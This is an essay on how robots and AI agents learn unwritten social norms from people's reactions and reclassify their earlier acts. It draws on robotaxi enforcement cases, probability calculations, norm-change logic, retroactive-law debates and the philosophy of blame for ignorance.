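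Other people may express their disapproval only in a questionnaire. In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception of and Trust* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), a robot cheated and made loud noises during a scavenger hunt. Participants noticed the violations, and their trust, enjoyment and discomfort differed from those of a group whose robot behaved well. The researchers concluded that the violations had harmed people's attitudes to the robot. A robot could learn from such a change in attitude only if it could detect the change, for example because people began to avoid the robot.

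When someone operates a robot remotely, people also have to decide whether the robot or its operator was responsible for what it did. In *Blame my telepresence robot* (2017), participants met several people who introduced themselves through a robot they operated remotely. Sometimes the robot came too close, and the experimenters varied whether participants attributed this to the robot or to its operator. How much participants liked the operator depended on the combination of how close the robot came and whom they held responsible.

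This is weak evidence, because the analysis covered only 20 people. The robot then broke down and its replacement produced different results, so the researchers left out data from another 20 people. Video comparisons suggested that how accurately each robot followed its path affected whom people held responsible. A small mechanical difference may therefore shift blame between a machine and a person.

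### Robots and cars in public

Outside the laboratory, people often help a robot instead of criticising it. Stedtler and Leventi cite field research in which construction workers, service workers and other passers-by spontaneously did "accommodation work" for delivery robots. Suppose a robot blocks a narrow pavement and a builder moves a barrier to let it past. The builder may have found it a nuisance, but the robot would record only that its route became clear. If it learned from this, it might choose the same pavement the next day.

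Driverless cars can cause more serious trouble. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, reports that as many as five Waymo robotaxis blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. In California, a driver said that two Waymos had boxed her in for nearly 50 minutes, and she called the emergency services. Her complaint went to a telephone operator, so the two cars may have had no sign that anyone objected to where they had stopped.

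Official sanctions work in a similar way. Driverless cars in California used to break traffic rules without penalty, as the Miami Herald reported before new regulations took effect in July 2026. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. According to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an officer who stops a car leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was dangerous.

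A DMV spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour. This matches the last step of the path model, because the manufacturer could have prevented the violation. But the car itself may not detect the sanction. In November 2026, one Waymo drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen, as Maxwell (2026) describes in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*.

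The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of the cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, the DMV restricted the company's permit.

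The officer's swerve was the only reaction in this sequence that the car could have perceived directly. To learn a norm from it, the car would have to recognise the swerve as an objection to what the car had just done. If the car registered only an obstacle, as the ward robot did when the trolley blocked its way, it would learn to brake when a patrol car swerves in front of it but might still try to pass the next one.

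The California DMV imposed its freeway ban on Waymo itself. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that there had been no collision. The DMV was apparently responding to the risk and the repetition, so a learner that counted something as a violation only after an injury would have missed the reason for the sanction. The ban was meant to protect the public and may not have been meant as a punishment, but it expressed disapproval and was costly for Waymo.

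Sanctioning a company has advantages. Its engineers can change the software in every car, so hundreds of cars can benefit from three cars' mistake. The DMV also explained its objection in words, which a honking driver can't easily do. But neither advantage guarantees that the cars will improve. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, and had filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions. The problem came back after it resumed the rides.

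The DMV's ban would also be poor training data on its own. It came six days after the cars drove into the closed area on Route 101, and it applied to every mile of freeway in the state, including those where the cars had driven well. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Even a car in Phoenix that had never entered a construction zone lost access. If that car learned only from where it was allowed to go, it would learn that freeways are forbidden. To teach it what the cars did wrong, engineers have to match the DMV's reasons to recordings of the incidents.

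Fines can also be misleading because they may apply only above a threshold. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the fines apply when a car blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes. A system that learned only from these fines would treat blocking an ambulance for 29 minutes as acceptable.

All these official sanctions enforce explicit rules. A driver annoyed that a robotaxi waits too long to let people merge can't ask the DMV to restrict its permit. She might honk or swear at it, but unless the car records this or she complains to the company, its engineers may never find out. A company that relied only on official notices could produce cars that obeyed the law but still irritated the people around them.

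### When the robot doesn't get the message

Blame will probably keep falling on people as robots become more capable. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot and cruise control, found that responsibility remained focused on humans even as machines took over more of the work. Stedtler and Leventi add that if people expect a disadvantaged group to make up for robots' errors, its members may receive more than their share of blame when they fail to do so.

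On the ward, someone might scold a cleaner for letting the robot cut through the queue. The robot would see the cleaner wipe a table and then get scolded, and might conclude that nobody should wipe tables near the queue. Savarimuthu and colleagues' search method would be especially prone to this mistake because it groups events by pairs of people. To find the real cause, the robot has to consider that people can sanction one party for another's actions.

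The pattern in Meier and colleagues' third study could also hide a violation. Suppose the robot cuts through the queue just as a visitor steps backwards without looking, and they collide. People may mostly blame the visitor, even though they would have objected to the robot if it alone had been at fault. Their silence about the robot would not mean that they approved of what it did.

Silence is even more misleading if people rarely tell robots off. The earlier calculation assumed that people on the ward reproach 30% of violations and 1% of acceptable acts, and that the robot starts 20% sure that there is a norm against cutting through. Suppose the norm applies to both robots and visitors, but people reproach only 2% of a robot's violations. The robot cuts through 20 times over a few days without any reaction, then sees someone tell a visitor off for doing the same. The table shows how the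 robot's belief changes when it uses the correct rate for robots and when it doesn't.

| Rate at which the robot thinks people reproach robots' violations | Chance of a norm after 20 silent crossings | Chance after it sees the visitor told off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 17% | 86% |

Using the wrong rate makes the robot so sure there is no norm that it dismisses the telling-off as bad temper. If the rate is right, it learns almost nothing from its own crossings and a great deal from the visitor's. The robot should therefore estimate how often people react to robots separately from how often they react to each other. To do this, it can again use norms it already knows, counting only reactions to its own violations.

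The hospital can also pass complaints on to the robot. A useful record would include what the person objected to, when and where it happened, and whether they blamed the robot or a member of staff. The robot could then use its log to match the complaint to the right act. But people who complain are probably angrier than most, and may be complaining about an earlier incident instead of the latest one. Some will want the robot removed whatever it did.

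Even a perfect record of sanctions on visitors wouldn't show what people on the ward expect of robots. Staff may want a robot with urgent medicine to take the shortest route, while patients may want it to keep further away from their beds than a nurse would. Meier and colleagues' results suggest that people hold autonomous machines to much the same standards as humans, but the research behind Lee and colleagues' experiment found that people expect different things of the two. In the meantime, the robot could stop at the gap and ask whether it may come through, since someone who would never bother to tell off a robot might still answer its question.

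## Can an agent tell whether its earlier acts broke a norm it has just learned?

Whether the delivery robot broke a norm by cutting through the queue at 09:10 depends on what people on the ward accepted then, and the telling-off at 09:20 is only indirect evidence of that.

The log fits both a norm that was already in force when the robot crossed and one that began later. A third possibility is that the ward had a different norm at the time and has changed it since.

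| Case | Example | How the robot should mark its crossing |
|---|---|---|
| In force, but unknown to the robot | The ward has kept its queue closed for years | Violation |
| Began later | At 09:15, a nurse asks everyone to close up the line | Acceptable |
| Changed | Until 09:15, robots could cut through only with medicine, and now they can't cut through at all | Acceptable if it was carrying medicine, otherwise a violation |

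A change can even reverse a norm. Suppose that until 09:15 the ward's norm was to use the gap, because going round the end of the queue meant squeezing past a sleeping patient. A visitor who went round at 09:05 broke that norm, although the same route would be correct now. A robot that knew only the latest norm would wrongly mark the visitor's act as acceptable and its own crossing as a violation.

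### Checking old records against a new rule

Once a robot has learned an explicit rule, it can check its whole log for violations, because an agent's history determines whether it broke such a rule. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) sorts recorded car journeys on a simulated motorway in this way, by whether they broke a norm. Each norm has a condition, a prohibited state and a deadline. For example, a vehicle that enters the second kilometre must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. A car breaks this norm by doing 80 km/h in the fourth kilometre, but not in the eighth.

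Dell'Anna and colleagues wanted to improve the norms rather than judge the drivers. A separate evaluator labels each journey as good or bad for the system's objectives, such as low emissions and short travel times. Their method then revises the norm so that it prohibits more of the bad journeys and fewer of the good ones.

| Journey | Label | Under the original norm | Under the revised norm |
|---|---|---|---|
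| 1 | Good | Complies | Complies |
| 2 | Bad | Complies | Violates |
| 3 | Good | Violates | Complies |
| 4 | Bad | Violates | Violates |

The last column shows whether the revised norm would allow such a journey in future, not whether the driver broke the norm in force at the time. Journey 2 is marked "violates", but its driver obeyed the norm in force then. The driver on journey 3 broke that norm, even though the revised norm would allow the same journey.

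Language models can do this kind of checking too, with the same risk. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that acts as a judge. The judge receives a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, from oldest to newest, and returns 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if uncertain and 0 for no violation. The prompt limits it to the norms and actions provided. Unless the list includes starting dates, the judge cannot distinguish new norms from old ones and will apply a new norm to actions the agent took before it was added.

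The log may also lack a fact that the rule depends on. Suppose the robot learns that people mind cutting through a queue only when someone in it is on a drip, but its log doesn't record who had one. If 30% of the ward's queues include someone on a drip, the chance that the robot's crossing broke the norm is about 30%, even if the robot is certain that the norm was in force. A robot can't know in advance which details later rules will depend on, so it has a reason to keep the original camera footage as well as its own summary, although patients' privacy is a strong reason not to keep footage from a hospital ward.

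### How likely is it that the norm was already in force?

The earlier calculation for the ward's log assumed that the norm didn't change during the morning. To allow for a change, the robot needs to add a hypothesis that the norm began just before the reproach. Suppose the robot starts with an 18% probability that the norm was in force all morning, 2% that it began just before 09:20, and 80% that there is no norm. As before, people reproach 30% of violations and 1% of acceptable acts. The robot multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of two silences followed by a reproach under that hypothesis, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

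| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of two silences and a reproach | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force all morning | 18% | 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.147 | 65.9% |
| Began just before 09:20 | 2% | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.294 | 14.6% |
| No norm | 80% | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0098 | 19.5% |

The probability that the norm is in force now is the sum of the first two results, or about 80%. The probability that it was in force at 09:10 is about 66%. The evidence supports a new norm more strongly than an old one because a new norm better explains why nobody objected earlier, when there was nothing yet to object to.

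The robot should therefore record a 66% chance that its crossing broke a norm, and the same chance for the visitor who cut through at 09:00. If it had to choose one answer, it should choose "violation", though that answer would be wrong about a third of the time.

The result depends heavily on how likely a sudden change was to begin with.

| Starting probabilities (all morning, just begun, no norm) | In force at 09:20 | In force at 09:10 |
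|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0%, 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 18%, 2%, 80% | 80% | 66% |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 85% | 28% |

The robot is most confident about the present norm in the last row, yet there it should mark its own crossing as probably acceptable. An agent that judged its past acts by its confidence in the current norm would make its worst mistakes in situations like this.

Even 2% is a generous estimate of the chance of a sudden change. If norms like this one last about a year, the chance that a norm now in force began in the last ten minutes is roughly 1 in 50,000. The robot should assume a much higher chance only if it has a particular reason, such as a change of shift, a new sign or a nurse who has just spoken to the queue. A long run of silences is another sign of a recent change. If the robot had seen ten silent crossings instead of two, the original starting probabilities would give a 49% chance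 that there is a norm now, but only an 11% chance that one was in force during those crossings.

The calculation also assumes that people reproach a robot's violations as often as a visitor's. If they reproach only 2% of a robot's violations, the silence after the robot's crossing is very weak evidence against the norm, and the probability that the norm was in force at 09:10 rises from 66% to 73%. The robot would still have to consider whether the norm applies to robots.

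Further reproaches would do little to show whether the norm already existed at 09:10. A second independent reproach at 09:30 would raise the probability that the norm exists now to 99%, but the probability that it existed at 09:10 to only 81%. More reproaches could never raise the second figure above 82%, because they are equally likely whether the norm is ten years or ten minutes old. The robot needs evidence about the past, such as last week's footage of people going round or the date on a notice.

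The agent could also ask someone. Suppose a nurse replies, "People have always gone round." If she would say this 80% of the time when the norm had been in force all morning and 10% of the time otherwise, her answer raises the probability that the norm was in force at 09:10 from 66% to 94%. This assumes that she remembers correctly. People who have recently adopted a norm may come to believe they always had it, and the more often that happens, the weaker her answer is as evidence.

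### The blocked attempt

If the norm was in force all morning, it was also in force at 08:50, when the trolley blocked the robot's attempt, so the probability is again 66%. But a rule against cutting through doesn't cover an attempt that failed. Dell'Anna and colleagues' prohibitions don't cover failed attempts either, because an agent violates a prohibition only if the prohibited state occurs.

To reclassify the attempt, the robot has to estimate the chance that people also objected to attempts. Suppose it thinks this chance is 80% if they objected to cutting through. The probability that its attempt broke a norm is then 0.66 × 0.80, or about 53%. The 80% is only an assumption, but a high figure seems reasonable, since the participants in Cushman's experiments thought failed attempts to cause harm almost as wrong as successful ones. But pushing into a queue is much less serious than burning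 someone's hand, and people may not care about a minor offence that didn't happen.

The robot can judge its own attempts more easily than a visitor's because it can look up the route it had planned, whereas it has to guess what a visitor was trying to do from the way he moves. If the planned route ran through the gap, the robot was trying to cut through. If it had planned to stop at the gap and wait for people to make room, it probably wasn't doing anything they would mind. A robot that stored only its position would later find a record of itself standing in front of a trolley, but couldn't tell from that record why it was there.

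### Putting dates on norms

Laws change often, so logicians who study them have had to work out how to reason about old cases under new rules. Some of the early work left out time. Frantz and Pigozzi (2018), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson began by studying changes to legal codes, then developed a theory of belief revision with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. The theory describes how to add a statement to a set, or remove one, while keeping the set consistent.

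A robot could use belief revision to replace "people may cut through" with "people may not cut through". But it would then have one undated rule and could not work out what was acceptable an hour ago. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) concluded that belief revision could not properly model the repeal of laws. However, *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) later showed that a restricted version can capture some important aspects of repeal.

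Governatori and Rotolo proposed two timelines. One lists the successive versions of the legal system. The other runs inside each version and shows which rules apply on which dates under that version. In their example, a tax law in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone whose income in the previous year exceeded $100,000. On 15 February, the legislature lowers the rate to 30%. An employee above the threshold pays the 50% rate if she files her return on 20 January but the 30% rate if she files after 15 February, although her income is the same. Determining the rate requires specifying both the version of the law and the date within it.

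A norm learner also needs to record both the time of an act and the time it judged that act, but for a different reason than a legal system does. A legislature can change the legal status of a past act by passing a retroactive law. Events on the ward at 09:20 can't change what people accepted at 09:10, but they can change the robot's evidence about it.

| When the robot makes the judgement | Chance that a norm was in force at 09:10 |
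|---|---|
| Just after its own crossing | 10% |
| Just after the telling-off | 66% |
| After the nurse's answer | 94% |

If the robot kept only the latest figure, it would appear to have cut through while 94% sure that it shouldn't. The older entry shows that it had little reason to expect an objection at the time.

*Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective* (Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that can change norms while it is monitoring agents. Its four operations differ in whether they put a norm into effect (promulgation) or remove one, and in whether the change applies to the past.

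| | From now on (*ex nunc*) | From the outset (*ex tunc*) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a norm | Prospective promulgation | Retroactive promulgation |
| Removing a norm | Abrogation | Annulment |

For retroactive promulgation, the system creates a second monitor that contains only the new norm. This monitor replays every event since monitoring began, identifies who would have complied with or violated the norm, and passes the results to the main monitor. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues warn that this can produce a huge number of violations at once and think few situations call for it. Many constitutions prohibit retroactive laws, and Maranhão and colleagues note that new laws and repeals usually take effect only on publication or later.

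Prospective promulgation also replays past events, but only to find out whom the norm now applies to. For example, a Spanish law from 2005 required bars larger than 100 square metres to have a separate smoking area. A monitor that had recorded a bar's size before the law began could assume that the size had not changed. Suppose the robot on the ward parks across a doorway at 09:00, and a norm against blocking doorways begins at 09:15. The first fifteen minutes were acceptable, but if the robot is still there at 09:16, it is breaking the norm, so its arrival should be taken into account even though it came before the norm.

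A norm can be removed by abrogation or annulment, and the two affect old violations differently. Abrogation leaves earlier violations in place. In an example that Frantz and Pigozzi take from Governatori and Rotolo, a court in 2008 still applies a norm abrogated in 2007 if the events took place in 2006. Annulment also cancels the norm's past effects. In the system designed by Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues, a person imprisoned for violating a norm should go free if the norm is annulled, but has to serve the rest of the sentence if it is abrogated.

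Abrogating a norm instead of annulling it can have odd results. Spain amended its law in 2011 to forbid smoking areas in bars altogether. If the monitor abrogates the 2005 norm, a large bar that never built a smoking area still has to build one to make up for the old violation, then remove it to comply with the new norm. Annulling the 2005 norm would avoid this.

Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer's *Programming norm change* (2010) deals with obligations that are already in force when a norm changes. According to Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues, its rules for changing norms can either revise these obligations or leave them as they are. Suppose the ward gives robots five minutes to fetch a cleaner after a spill, then shortens this to two while a robot is on its way. The programmer can choose whether that robot still has five minutes. However, Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues say the framework doesn't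 support issuing norms retroactively.

In these systems, someone with authority announces each change. None of the operations therefore exactly describes what happens when a robot discovers a norm, but each has a useful counterpart in that case.

| What the robot finds out | Closest operation | What it should do with earlier acts |
|---|---|---|
| The norm was already in force | Retroactive promulgation | Check every act since the norm began |
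| The norm has only just begun | Prospective promulgation | Leave earlier acts as they are |
| The norm has ended | Abrogation | Keep the violations from when it was in force |
| There was never such a norm | Annulment | Remove every violation based on it |

Replaying the robot's log to check for a norm that was already in force resembles retroactive promulgation only in procedure. A legislature that backdates a law applies a standard that people could not have followed at the time, whereas the robot applies an existing standard that it has only just learned. If the ward has replaced one norm with another, the robot should abrogate the old norm and promulgate the new one prospectively.

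Removing a violation from the log may not be enough, because the robot may have drawn other conclusions from it. Suppose the robot marks the crossing at 09:00 as a violation, infers that this visitor ignores norms, and stops treating his behaviour as evidence of what the ward accepts. It then learns that no norm existed. Governatori and Rotolo's annulment method withdraws the annulled rule's conclusions and everything that depends on them, but keeps any conclusion with independent support. If the robot had also seen the visitor ignore a "staff only" sign, it could go on discounting his example. If not, it should start learning from him again. To tell these cases apart, the robot has to record its reasons for each conclusion.

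Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues give algorithms for their four operations but no experimental results. All these methods take the rules and their dates as given, whereas the robot has only probabilities for them. It could run the check once for each hypothesis about when the norm began and weight each result by that hypothesis's probability, as the calculation for the ward's log did on a small scale.

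### Relabelling stored experience

Some reinforcement learners also review their past actions when they learn something new about what people want. They keep a replay buffer, a store of past situations, actions and rewards, and learn from the same experiences many times. The rewards come from a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict people's preferences. When the model changes, the rewards in the buffer become outdated.

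Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with this by relabelling the whole buffer after every update. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. The reward model learns from these choices using the following formula, in which R is the total reward it predicts for a clip:

chance of preferring clip A to clip B = e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

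Suppose the ward robot's reward model assigns 1 to a clip of the robot cutting through the queue and 0 to a clip of the robot going round. The model then predicts a 73% chance that a nurse will prefer the first clip. If she keeps choosing the second, training might lower the reward for cutting through to −2, which would reduce the predicted chance to 12%.

The robot now changes the reward stored with its 09:10 crossing from 1 to −2. Suppose its estimate of the value of cutting through starts at 1 and moves a quarter of the way towards the stored reward each time it replays the crossing. The estimate falls to 0.25 after one replay and to −0.31 after two, so the robot will prefer to go round, even though it hasn't cut through again. If the stored reward were still 1, replaying the crossing would have left the estimate at 1.

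Lee, Smith and Abbeel found that relabelling significantly improved learning in a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk from 1,400 comparisons. Without it, the agent learned from a mixture of rewards from different versions of the reward model. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) also relabels every stored experience whenever its reward model changes, but its comparisons come from a language model instead of a person. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains a reward model on a fixed set of human preferences and uses it to label all the stored experience before the agent starts learning.

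The reward model applies its latest standard to every experience, whatever the date, so the robot's 09:10 crossing would get −2 even if the norm began at 09:15. That label is right for planning, because the robot needs to know what to expect if it cuts through again. But it doesn't show whether the robot broke a norm at 09:10, because the crossing would get the same label even if nobody had minded it then.

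Relabelling also erases information needed for such a judgement. It overwrites the old reward of 1, removing any sign that the robot once had reason to think cutting through was fine. If the ward reopened the gap at noon and the nurse began to prefer the shortcut, the next update would make the reward positive again, erasing the record of even a real violation.

Developers could keep the old labels and save a dated copy of each reward model, then check how the robot would have rated an act at the time. But this would show what the robot had learned by then, which may differ from what people on the ward accepted. A model from 09:10 would rate the crossing as acceptable even if the norm had been in force for years.

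### Testing reclassification

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether an artificial agent can correctly reclassify its earlier acts after learning a norm. The existing tests measure later behavior. Li and colleagues test whether the newcomer follows the norm in new episodes, and Jacniacki and Bilski measure how often a model breaks the norm again after its first violation. An agent could do perfectly on both measures without being able to identify which of its earlier acts broke the norm.

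NormGym would need only a few changes to test this. It already determines whether each agent's move is permissible, so the researchers have the correct answers. After the learning phase, they could give the newcomer a full record of its moves and ask it to mark the violations. Every violation currently draws a red cross, so the newcomer could find them just by looking for the crosses. To prevent this, the researchers would have to leave some violations unsanctioned, as people on a real ward do.

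A test would also have to vary when the norm began. Suppose a newcomer leaves by the bottom door ten times in the first 100 steps without any reaction, then sees another agent get a red cross for doing the same. In half the episodes, the norm would have been in force from the start, with the crosses missing by chance. In the other half, it would begin at step 101. An agent that applied its latest rule to all its past acts would judge the ten exits correctly if the norm had been in force from the start, and wrongly if it began at step 101. An agent that assumed any act without a reaction was allowed would do the opposite. To do well in both cases, the newcomer would need evidence of when the norm began, such as whether the other agents had been avoiding that door before step 101.

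## Should anyone be blamed under a norm they learned afterwards?

Suppose the nurse's answer convinces the robot that people on the ward objected all morning to anyone cutting through. Then the visitor broke a norm by crossing at 09:00, and so did the robot at 09:10. Even so, they may not deserve blame, because the robot didn't know about the norm and the visitor may not have known either. If the norm began only at 09:15, blame is even harder to defend, since the norm didn't exist when they crossed.

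Lawyers have mostly debated rules made after the act, while philosophers have mostly debated rules that already existed but that the person didn't know.

### Laws that reach into the past

A retroactive law changes the legal consequences of something people did before the law existed. Zoldan's *The Civil Ex Post Facto Clause* gives several reasons why lawyers have long disliked such laws. One is that they deny people fair warning, because people can't tell what will make them liable if the legislature can change the law later. A driver who parks legally on Monday can do nothing to avoid a fine if a parking ban passed on Tuesday also covers Monday.

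Another reason is that retroactive laws make power easier to abuse. A council that bans last week's parking can look up whose cars were there, which it can't do if the ban starts next week. Lawmakers can also use retroactive laws to do favours. Zoldan imagines that an oil company's gross negligence causes an enormous spill, and lawmakers then cap what the company has to pay with a law backdated to the day before the explosion.

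These objections are much older than modern democracy. According to Ius et Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity*, the Roman emperor Justinian's legal code limited new laws to future cases, unless a law expressly covered pending cases. Thomas Hobbes called punishment under a retroactive law "an act of hostility". The English jurist William Blackstone thought retroactive laws were even more unreasonable than the emperor Caligula's practice of posting his laws in small writing on a high pillar.

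Legal protection against retroactive rules is often narrower than the principle behind it. The United States Constitution forbids retroactive ("ex post facto") laws, but since 1798 the Supreme Court has applied this ban only to criminal laws. Zoldan argues this is a historical mistake, because American judges and lawyers of the period also used the phrase for laws about debts and property.

### Fuller, Hart and the informers

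Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argues that retroactive laws harm the legal system as well as the people they punish. He imagines a king who leaves his country in anarchy and every six months passes a law declaring everything done so far to be legal. Nobody would say this country had a legal system, because its laws could never guide anyone. A single retroactive law can exist only because most other laws apply to future acts. Each new one weakens those other laws, since people have to wonder whether the government will change them after the fact too.

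Fuller had in mind a real case from the summer of 1934, when the Nazis killed more than seventy members of their own party and, within days, Hitler's cabinet passed a law making the killings lawful.

However, in his later book *The Morality of Law*, Fuller accepted that a retroactive law is sometimes indispensable for correcting an earlier mistake. In his example, a law makes marriages valid only if the certificate carries an official stamp, but the state's printing press breaks down and couples marry without the stamps. A later law that validates these marriages is retroactive, but it protects people who would otherwise suffer for something they couldn't have avoided.

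The other exception concerned people who had used Nazi law to get rid of their enemies. In 1944, a German soldier home on leave told his wife it was a pity that Hitler had survived the July assassination attempt. She was seeing other men and wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him. A military court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. In 1949, prosecutors charged her with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, an offence under the 1871 criminal code, which had stayed in force under the Nazis. She replied that his remarks had been a crime at the time, so she had only helped to enforce the law.

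An appeal court found her guilty. The British legal philosopher Hart (1958) understood the court to have ruled that the Nazi law was too immoral to count as law. He objected that this hid a painful choice: Germany could either leave her unpunished or punish her under an openly retroactive law, knowingly giving up an important principle. Hart called such laws odious but thought passing one would at least have been honest.

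Fuller replied that a retroactive law would also have had to treat the Nazi laws as void, so the dispute was about whether courts or legislators should do the "dirty work". He thought the Nazi system had ignored its own rules so often that courts could deny it was law at all. But he would have preferred a retroactive law, to mark a clean break with the past and keep this exceptional task separate from judges' ordinary work. Course notes from Pomona College argue that Fuller misread Hart as recommending such a law. The notes seem right, since Hart also listed the option of leaving the woman unpunished and never said which he would choose.

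Both men were arguing from a mistaken account of the court's ruling, which the legal scholar H. O. Pappe corrected soon afterwards, as Dyzenhaus explains in *The Grudge Informer Case Revisited*. The court had accepted the Nazi laws as valid but held that the wife had no duty to report her husband and had deliberately used the military court as her instrument.

In a very similar case in 1952, Germany's Federal Supreme Court reasoned more simply that the military court had broken the law of its own time. The Nazi law in question covered only public remarks, and a husband confiding in his wife was not speaking in public. The judges could therefore convict the informer under the old rules, without needing a new one.

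Hart's point about honesty also applies to how the robot describes its own past. If people on the ward began to mind only at 09:15, the robot should not report that it broke a norm at 09:10, even though it will go round the queue tomorrow either way.

### Why social norms don't quite fit

Groups leave most social norms unannounced and expect newcomers to learn them by watching others, asking, or noticing a raised eyebrow. If fair warning required an announcement, nobody could be to blame for breaking these norms.

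For social norms, fair warning must mean that a person could reasonably have found out in time. A visitor who sees ten people standing in a line has been warned even if nobody speaks to him, but he gets little warning from two people waiting a metre apart, both reading. Fuller called a secret law the greatest of legal monstrosities, and a norm that insiders know but never reveal to outsiders has the same fault. New staff have no chance to comply if their colleagues expect them to bring cake on their second Friday but reveal this only by resenting those who don't.

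People often first learn of a norm when someone reproaches them for breaking it. When a host says, "We take our shoes off here," she corrects a guest for something he has already done, but mostly tells him what to do from now on. People accept this because the penalty is so small, and would be less tolerant if she charged him for cleaning the carpet. The case for warning people before penalizing them gets stronger as the penalty grows, which may also be why courts guard against retroactivity more strictly in criminal law than in civil law.

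The worry about arbitrary power also applies to informal norms. Suppose a new employee heats up fish in the office microwave, and colleagues who already dislike her say that nobody does that here. If a popular colleague did it last week without complaint, her critics probably invented the norm to target her. An informal group has no constitution to prevent this, but an observer can check whether the group held anyone else to the norm before.

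### Does ignorance excuse?

Suppose now that the norm did exist, and that someone broke it without knowing. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), defend an argument that excuses a surprising number of people. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
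2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if this came from an earlier failing for which they are to blame, such as not bothering to ask.
3. If they didn't realise that the earlier failing was wrong, the same test applies to that failing.
4. So blame always has to start with something the person did while knowing that it was wrong.

Suppose a guest tramples his hosts' seedlings because he never read the note they left him. He is to blame if he knew he ought to read it and didn't bother, but not if he mistook it for a takeaway menu. Rosen applies the same reasoning to an ancient slave owner in a society where nobody questioned slavery. He thinks owning slaves was wrong, but that it would be unfair to blame this man for failing to see it.

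Elizabeth Harman, in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), rejects the second step when the ignorance is about morality. In her view, someone who sincerely believes that other people's suffering doesn't matter cares too little about it, and deserves blame for both the belief and acting on it, even if no earlier failing led to the belief. Ignorance of ordinary facts is different, because a host who serves nuts without knowing that a guest is allergic may still care about the guest a great deal.

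William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), instead thinks that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed because of faults such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. This blame doesn't have to trace back to something they did knowing it was wrong. Arrogance, for example, may keep a man from ever realising that he should listen to others.

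In 1952 Germany's Federal Supreme Court took a position close to FitzPatrick's. A jury had accepted the informer's plea that she trusted the military court and, without higher education, couldn't have recognised its abuses. The Federal Supreme Court disagreed. According to Dyzenhaus, it thought such a mistake would excuse only someone who couldn't be expected to understand what ordinary members of the public knew well enough, that the regime used its courts for terror.

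These philosophers' views, applied to the hospital queue, suggest different answers about whether the visitor at 09:00 is to blame, depending on what was in his mind.

| The visitor | Zimmerman and Rosen | Harman | FitzPatrick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that people go round and had no good reason to cut through | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| Had just arrived and took the queue for two separate groups | Excused | Excused | Excused |
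| Was reading his phone and didn't notice the queue | Excused, unless he knew he should look up | Excused, unless it shows that he doesn't care about others | To blame if he was careless |
| Sincerely thinks that other people's time doesn't matter | Excused, unless this came from something he knew was wrong | To blame | To blame if he had a fair chance to learn better |

The disagreement is mostly about the last two rows. It matters less for social norms than for slavery, because whether people on a ward mind something is a fact about those people, and a newcomer can get it wrong while caring about them as much as anyone does. Harman's view therefore gives little reason to blame newcomers who didn't know, but good reason to blame one who saw that people minded and thought it unimportant. FitzPatrick's view seems the most useful for norms that newcomers have to discover, since it makes blame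 depend directly on whether they had a fair chance to discover them.

The robot had some reason for doubt when it reached the gap. Under the earlier assumptions, and after one silent crossing, it should have put the chance of a norm at about 13%. Suppose that cutting through gains 1 point, breaking a norm loses 3, and stopping to ask loses 0.2. Cutting straight through is then worth 1 − 0.13 × 3 = 0.61 points on average. If the robot asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can cut through 87% of the time, which is worth 0.87 − 0.2 = 0.67 points. The robot should therefore have asked, though by a small margin. If asking had lost it 0.3 points, it would have been right not to ask.

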